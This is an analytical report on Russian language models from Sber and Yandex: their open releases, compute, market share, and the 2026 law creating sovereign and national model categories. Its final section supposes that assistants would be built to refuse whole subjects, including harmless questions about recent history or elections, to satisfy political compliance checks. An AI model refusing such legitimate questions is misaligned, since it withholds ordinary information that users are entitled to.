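| June 2022 | YaLM-100B (Yandex) | 100 billion | all | base | Apache 2.0 |
| about December 2024 | GigaChat-20B-A3B (Sber) | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | base and assistant | MIT |
| February 2025 | YandexGPT 5 Lite (Yandex) | 8 billion | all | base; assistant a month later | Yandex's own |
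| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (Sber) | 702 billion | 36 billion | assistant | MIT |
| Spring 2026 | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra (Sber) | 702 billion | 36 billion | assistant | MIT |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Sber) | 432 billion | 28 billion | base and assistant | open source, according to Sber |
| September 2026 | Alice AI Search Pretrain (Yandex) | "compact" | part | base | open to developers and researchers |
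| September 2026 | Alice AI Foundation LLM (Yandex) | 80 billion | 3 billion | base | Apache 2.0 |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 (Sber) | 708 billion | 41 billion | base and assistant | MIT |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 37B (Sber) | 37 billion | 4 billion | assistant | noncommercial, individuals only |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both let anyone use, change and resell a model, as long as they keep the legal notices. Yandex's licence for YandexGPT 5 Lite is stricter, allowing businesses to use the model free only up to 10 million output tokens a month. Above that, they need an agreement with Yandex.

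Alice AI Search Pretrain is the least conventional of these models. It combines a mixture of experts with an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads and selects information and another writes the answer, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026). Yandex published this base model but not the further-trained version it uses to write the AI answers in its search engine.

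A licence is of little use to someone who cannot run the model. A mixture of experts saves computation, but all its weights must be in memory because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per weight, GigaChat 4 takes up about 708 GB, more than the 640 GB on a standard server with eight 80 GB H100 chips. Sber's example setup uses two such servers, with 1,280 GB in total, which leaves about 572 GB for the text being processed and other needs. GigaChat 3.5, at 432 GB, fits on one server.

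Yandex's Foundation needs about 80 GB of memory, which would fill a single H100, so in practice a user needs two chips or a more compressed copy. GigaChat 4 37B needs about 40 GB and runs comfortably on one H100.

Sber's licences let any business use the giant model, which few can run, but don't let businesses freely use the small one, which many could run. This makes commercial sense because the flagship brings Sber attention and supports its claim to have built its own technology, while companies that want a GigaChat they can afford to run still have to deal with Sber. In its statement on opening GigaChat 3, Sber described the release as "true technological sovereignty" and promised corporate clients a version with lower running costs, according to Business Report.

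Yandex has never released the weights of its best assistant. A competitor who had them could offer the same product. Releasing a base model helps competitors less, because they must still do the post-training. In return, outside developers test Yandex's designs, and readers of its technical report can judge whether Yandex did the pretraining. Монахова reports in *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM* that developers may use Foundation in commercial products free of charge, so Yandex gives up some control even when it releases only a base model.

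Sber's largest models have had few downloads. ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025) lists 595 for Ultra Preview and about 4,000 for the 10-billion-parameter Lightning model. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra had 195 in a month and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 1,308. PromptLayer's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B-750-v1-GGUF* lists 49,000 for an outside developer's version of the newer Lightning, but only two likes, so automated systems may account for many of the downloads. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

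Hugging Face's *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* describes how one outside developer compressed most of GigaChat 3.5's weights to about half a byte each. The developer had to leave the parts that choose between experts uncompressed, because errors there ruin the answers without an obvious failure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, expected Sber's small models to struggle in a field already full of similar ones (*Import AI 417*, 2025). Faisal notes that US sanctions also limit who can safely use anything from Sber.

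### Chips, money and people

Since 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Russia without a licence. Some still reach the country, including Sber's 32 H100s, but chips bought through intermediaries cost more, come in smaller numbers and have no manufacturer's support. Sber has designed some of its models around the shortage. GigaChat 3.5 is about 40% smaller than its predecessor and uses roughly a quarter as much memory for each token of a conversation, so the same hardware can serve more people.

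Money is also short. Valery Stromov of Yandex estimates that the company's investment in Alice AI is 20 to 30 times smaller than that of its Western competitors. The gap in results is smaller than the gap in investment suggests, largely because other developers publish so much. Sber got DeepSeek's architecture for free, as Yandex did Qwen's weights. Building on published work is much cheaper than doing it first, but it means waiting for others to publish.

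Both companies have had fewer engineers to draw on since the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. When Yandex split in 2024, its former Dutch parent kept a data centre in Finland and more than a thousand employees, many of them specialists in cloud computing and AI.

In June 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said that Russia was closing the gap with the leaders (BFM.ru, 2026). But in late September he told GigaConf, Sber's technology conference, "We are still behind, and I am afraid this lag will persist" (Говорит Москва, 2026). He put the lag behind Chinese models at about six months. In his view, the winner is whoever can run the most experiments at once, and Chinese developers have more computing power for that. He added that China trails the United States by about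 as much (Компьютерра, 2026), which would put Russia about a year behind the Americans.

Days later, at an information-security conference, Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed with Gref that building Russian AI under current conditions is very difficult, according to BFM.ru. Krainov expects unequal access to computing power to make Russia fall behind. Both men have an interest in saying so, since more computing power for Russian AI would benefit their companies first. But Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, argued at GigaConf that how people use a model is becoming more important than how large it is.

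### Do two programmes waste scarce resources?

Gref's own explanation is an argument for combining the two companies' efforts. Each company now uses scarce chip time and engineers to clean the same web archives, build a Russian tokenizer and learn to keep a mixture of experts stable. If progress depends on the number of experiments, a single programme could do this work once and use the chip time and engineers it saves for experiments that neither company can now run.

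Sber and Yandex would probably gain only modestly from pooling their resources. If their budgets were equal, combining them would narrow a gap of 20 to 30 times with Western competitors to 10 to 15 times. The final training run for Yandex's Foundation took only about a sixteenth of GigaChat 4's pretraining computation, so giving that run's chips to Sber would have made little difference to the larger model. Experiments and failed runs may use far more computation than the final run, but neither company publishes those figures.

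The two companies are also building different kinds of models. Sber has put most of its effort into very large models, while Yandex needs small, fast ones that can answer search queries at low cost. Open releases further reduce duplicated work. Yandex's engineers can study GigaChat 4's base model and checkpoints, and the licence even lets them start their next model from those weights. Sber can do the same with Yandex's Foundation. Neither company has so far announced a model built on the other's.

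## The contest for users, businesses and the state

Alice AI is the most popular AI assistant in Russia by most measures published in 2026. GigaChat ranks near the top of one of these measures and is missing from two others.

### Who uses the assistants

The mobile operator Beeline put Alice AI's share at 67% in the first quarter of 2026, DeepSeek's at 29% and ChatGPT's at 7%, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia*. The figures add up to 103%, so they are probably the shares of AI users who used each service, with some using more than one. Beeline used aggregated, anonymised data, most likely records of the services its subscribers' phones connected to.

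Such records would miss a lot of use. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and people who reach it through a VPN hide the destination from their operator. GigaChat, which is absent from the published ranking, also works inside Telegram and the Max messenger, where a question looks like any other message. The records would also miss some use of Alice, because smart speakers normally run on home broadband.

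Beeline also found that one Russian in nine uses AI. That is roughly 16 million people in a population of about 146 million, and 67% of them would be about 11 million. This seems low for an assistant built into speakers, televisions and the country's main search engine. Beeline probably counted visits to Alice AI's chat service and left out most requests made elsewhere.

Maksut Shadayev, the digital minister, ranked the assistants differently on 4 June at the St Petersburg economic forum, putting Alice first, Google's Gemini second and DeepSeek third, according to Interfax's *Шадаев назвал Алису лидером среди ИИ-ассистентов в России* (2026). He described Gemini's rise as rapid but gave no figures and did not explain how his ministry measures use. Gemini may have overtaken DeepSeek after Beeline's data ended in March, and the ministry may also be able to count people who use VPNs.

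GigaChat does much better in a survey about AI at work. VerKo (2026), in *«Алиса AI» и «ГигаЧат» обогнали ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Gemini*, reported on 30 June that Alice AI and GigaChat were ahead of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, and that people were starting to use AI at work without waiting for their employers to provide it. A survey can capture use through a messenger or a VPN, which an operator's records would miss. But people may prefer to name a Russian service when asked what they use at work, especially if their employer discourages foreign ones.

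Yandex's lead is fairly secure, since Alice comes first in both Beeline's data and the minister's ranking. Sber's position varies much more between sources. GigaChat may have a fair number of users at work but few elsewhere.

### Selling to businesses

Businesses can buy the models in two main ways. They can use a model in the developer's cloud and pay by the token, which requires no hardware of their own and suits uneven demand. They can also install a model on their own servers, an option Sber offers with GigaChat 4 37B. Installation costs more at the start but keeps documents inside the company, which matters to banks and hospitals.

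Both companies also offer platforms for building agents and other tools on top of their models. Sber opened GigaPlatform AI Studio in October 2026, according to CNews' *Сбербанк запустил платформу GigaPlatform AI Studio для проверки ИИ-гипотез и создания агентов* (2026). The platform is free, requires no programming and is meant for individuals, who can use it for personal tasks or work. Sber earns nothing directly from it, but an employee who builds a useful agent there may persuade an employer to pay for GigaChat.

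Yandex AI Studio offers business customers other developers' models as well as Yandex's own, so its usage shows which ones they choose. Yandex's models handled only 54% of the platform's tokens in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, which draws on the business daily Kommersant.

| Models on Yandex AI Studio | Share of tokens, first half of 2026 |
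|---|---|
| Yandex's own | 54% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 7.5% |
| All others | 3.8% |

The two Chinese families together had 34.7% of tokens, compared with 54% for Yandex's models. Artur Samigullin, who heads the platform, said the use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold in a year. Some of Yandex's 54% probably went to models with Chinese origins too. In documentation quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), Yandex confirms that it started Alice AI LLM from Qwen3-235B's weights, which it says cut the training time by an order of magnitude.

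A model's share of tokens can differ from its share of revenue, because prices vary between models and a model that reasons at length uses more tokens for the same answer. Yandex also earns money when a customer picks Qwen, because the customer still rents Yandex's computers. The period ended only a month after Yandex released its cheaper model, Alice AI LLM Flash, so the figures provide little evidence of whether lower prices are winning customers back.

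Other Russian clouds show the same trend. Customers of MWS Cloud, which belongs to the mobile operator MTS, used Chinese models 11 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. They used Qwen most, followed by GLM and Kimi. Cloud.ru's total token use grew 18-fold in less than eight months, and the company said Chinese models accounted for "a significant portion of demand". This is the closest evidence on Sber's side, but it is weak evidence about GigaChat because Cloud.ru left Sber's ecosystem in 2022.

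Meduza gives three reasons for the shift: Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones, they cost less for similar quality, and Russians can pay for them more easily. Another reason is that some Chinese models, such as Qwen, have open weights, so a Russian cloud provider can run them on its own machines. Customers can then use a Chinese model without sending data to China, which removes one of the strongest arguments for buying a Russian model.

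For a business customer, the main alternative to YandexGPT or GigaChat is often Qwen or DeepSeek. Neither Sber nor Yandex can easily beat them on price, because Alibaba and DeepSeek have already paid for the training and publish the trained models. However, the government can bar some customers from using foreign models.

### The 2026 law

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on support for AI technologies on 8 July 2026, according to its announcement, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России*. CNews (July 2026) reported that deputies took it through all three readings in two days. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and the government published the version signed by President Vladimir Putin on 26 July. The law took effect on 1 September,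 but its rules on sovereign and national models start on 1 March 2027.

The law covers large foundation models, which Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes as programs that perform intellectual tasks at or above human level, suit many different tasks and can serve as a basis for other software. They must have at least 1 billion parameters, which is a low threshold, since even the small YandexGPT 5 Lite has 8 billion.

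A developer who wants either status for a model must meet three conditions:

- The developer is a Russian company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens without a second citizenship control more than 50% of the votes.
- The model processes requests and stores data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to a Russian company.
- The model has passed a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

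The two categories differ in how much of the work the developer must do itself.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The Russian developer carries out every stage | The Russian developer sets and changes the essential characteristics, such as structure and adjustable parameters |
| Further condition | The developer can reproduce the whole process, including training | The components used have an open-source licence |

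Developers of both kinds of model must also take security measures, set rules for operating the model and keep technical documents that let others judge its safety.

In return, both categories get priority for state support, and the government will draw up the list of measures, according to *Григоренко: Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ* (Капранов, 2026). *Промпт перемен* (Белый, 2026) reports that the plans include simpler paperwork, help with renting data-centre space and common tests for the models. If the government publishes the test results, they could provide the direct comparison of GigaChat and Alice AI that the companies have avoided.

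The law's provisions on training data may be worth more than the paperwork. The developer of a sovereign or national model can train it on copyrighted works without infringing copyright if it obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely available for analysis. The law also provides for access to state data. According to Antipov (June 2026), the June draft required the government to get the agreement of the FSB, Russia's security service, to set the rules for using federal information systems in training.

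According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government can also decide which uses are open only to sovereign models, only to national models or to either, and it justifies this power by the need for safety in "sensitive" areas such as state information systems. This could help both companies against Chinese competitors, but it could also help Sber against Yandex, because a model that qualified only as national would be excluded from any use reserved for sovereign models.

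The law is still mostly a framework. Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said the government would now write the detailed rules and that deputies must return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year. The digital ministry had drafted a package of rules for large models by late November, according to Vedomosti.

### Which company fits which category

In June, Antipov reported that, according to unnamed sources, Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one. The difference comes from how the companies trained their models. Sber says it pretrained GigaChat itself, while Yandex built its flagship from weights that Alibaba had trained. Yandex could not reproduce Alibaba's training, but Alibaba had published the weights under an open licence, as the national category requires.

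The Russian state holds a majority stake in Sber, so ownership should not be an obstacle for it. Yandex's Dutch-registered parent, which owned it until 2024, would have been an obstacle. Yandex now has to show that the state or Russian citizens without a second citizenship control most of its votes.

GigaChat may not qualify as a sovereign model. Гончарук (2026), in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, wrote in the government's newspaper that developers may use only domestic components in sovereign models. Read strictly, that could exclude GigaChat, because Sber took the architecture for GigaChat 3 from DeepSeek. Pepeliaev Group's account is more favourable to Sber. Under it, the test is whether a Russian company did the work and can repeat it, and Sber can meet both conditions with a published design. The detailed rules will have to settle which reading applies.

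In September, Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, an experimental base model that it had trained from scratch. The model appears to meet the condition that ruled out its predecessors, so Yandex could probably seek sovereign status for it now. But the law grants that status to individual models, not developers, and the Alice AI assistant runs on other models. To seek the status for Alice AI, Yandex would first need to build the assistant on Foundation or a successor.

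Full pretraining also protects Yandex if the category of national AI models turns out to be narrow. In August the government set out criteria under which only developers who fully control a model's key components would qualify, according to Sostav's *Правительство определило требования к национальным ИИ-моделям* (2026). A developer that starts from Qwen can change every weight but cannot correct or repeat the original training. Officials could reasonably decide either way whether that counts as full control.

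In November Shadayev said he expected developers to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027, according to Церковный (2026) in the magazine Профиль. The two sovereign models could be one each from Sber and Yandex or two versions of GigaChat, so his forecast leaves Yandex's status unclear.

### Does the law protect the largest firms?

Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software group InfoWatch and lobbies for Russia's IT industry, argued that the law would in effect cement a monopoly of Sber and Yandex, according to bne IntelliNews. She also objected that it gives the government too much power and has almost no protections for citizens, such as a right to refuse the use of AI. She expects it to make Russia's lag permanent and lead to the collapse of the domestic industry.

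*Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), from the law firm Firm.One, makes a narrower argument. Few companies can enter the market because a newcomer needs large investments, computing power, electricity and data. State support and reserved uses would strengthen the companies already in it, and the competition authority could find them dominant. Dominant firms may not unreasonably refuse others access to data or obstruct competitors. The monopoly Kasperskaya describes would therefore face some legal limits, if the authority chose to enforce them against Sber, a state bank, and Yandex, the country's largest internet company.

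Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for the bill, did not answer the monopoly charge directly. He said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color" and to encourage its use in critically important fields. The government had already dropped two requirements from an earlier draft to meet some objections from business. That draft would have required developers to train sovereign and national models only on Russian data and to employ only Russian citizens to create them. Companies including Rosneft, MegaFon and Wildberries had warned that these rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to bring products to market.

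The national category is the best counterargument to Kasperskaya because it lets a company build on open foreign weights, which is already common in Russia. According to bne IntelliNews, tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe found that T-Bank's T-Pro, MTS's Cotype and Wildberries' BerryLM are all built on Qwen. If such models qualify, Sber and Yandex will have several competitors for state customers. If the August criteria exclude them, Kasperskaya will have been largely right. CNews (August 2026) expected that many AI companies would not get the status.

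The law may also do little to reduce Russia's dependence on Chinese models, because a ministry barred from buying Qwen could still buy a Russian adaptation of it.

In June, Shadayev said that Gemini and DeepSeek were "treading on the heels" of Alice and forcing Yandex to stay mobilised, then added that the state should support its own players. Wherever the government excludes foreign models, it also removes the competitive pressure he described.

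### Public services and the Gosuslugi assistant

The first reserved markets are likely to be large. Vedomosti reported that in August the government named education and public services as the first areas for priority use of sovereign and national models. By November Shadayev's list also included healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger the country. Priority use, unlike exclusive use, allows a foreign model where no Russian one is good enough.

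The most visible prize is a national AI assistant on Gosuslugi, the portal through which Russians apply for documents and benefits. Interfax reported the plan on 4 June, the same day Shadayev praised Alice. The portal handles personal data on most of the adult population, so its assistant is an obvious candidate for the law's rule on keeping data in Russia. If the government accepts either category, both companies can compete to supply the assistant. If it requires a sovereign model, Sber starts ahead, and Yandex has a strong reason to finish an assistant built on Foundation.

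### Limits on political answers

Any company that wants state customers will have to accept limits on what its model may answer. The check for compliance with law and values applies to both sovereign and national models, so neither Sber nor Yandex can avoid it by choosing one category over the other. The government will set the procedure, and the limits will depend largely on whether it tests a fixed list of questions or judges a model's behaviour more broadly.

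Since March 2022 Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces and for spreading what the state considers false information about them. A model that answered freely about the war in Ukraine could therefore fail the check on legal compliance alone, even without a separate test of values. The simplest protection for a developer is to make the assistant refuse whole subjects, because a refusal gives officials no statement to object to. But the assistant would then also refuse harmless questions about recent history or how elections work, which would be a bigger problem once schools use the same models.
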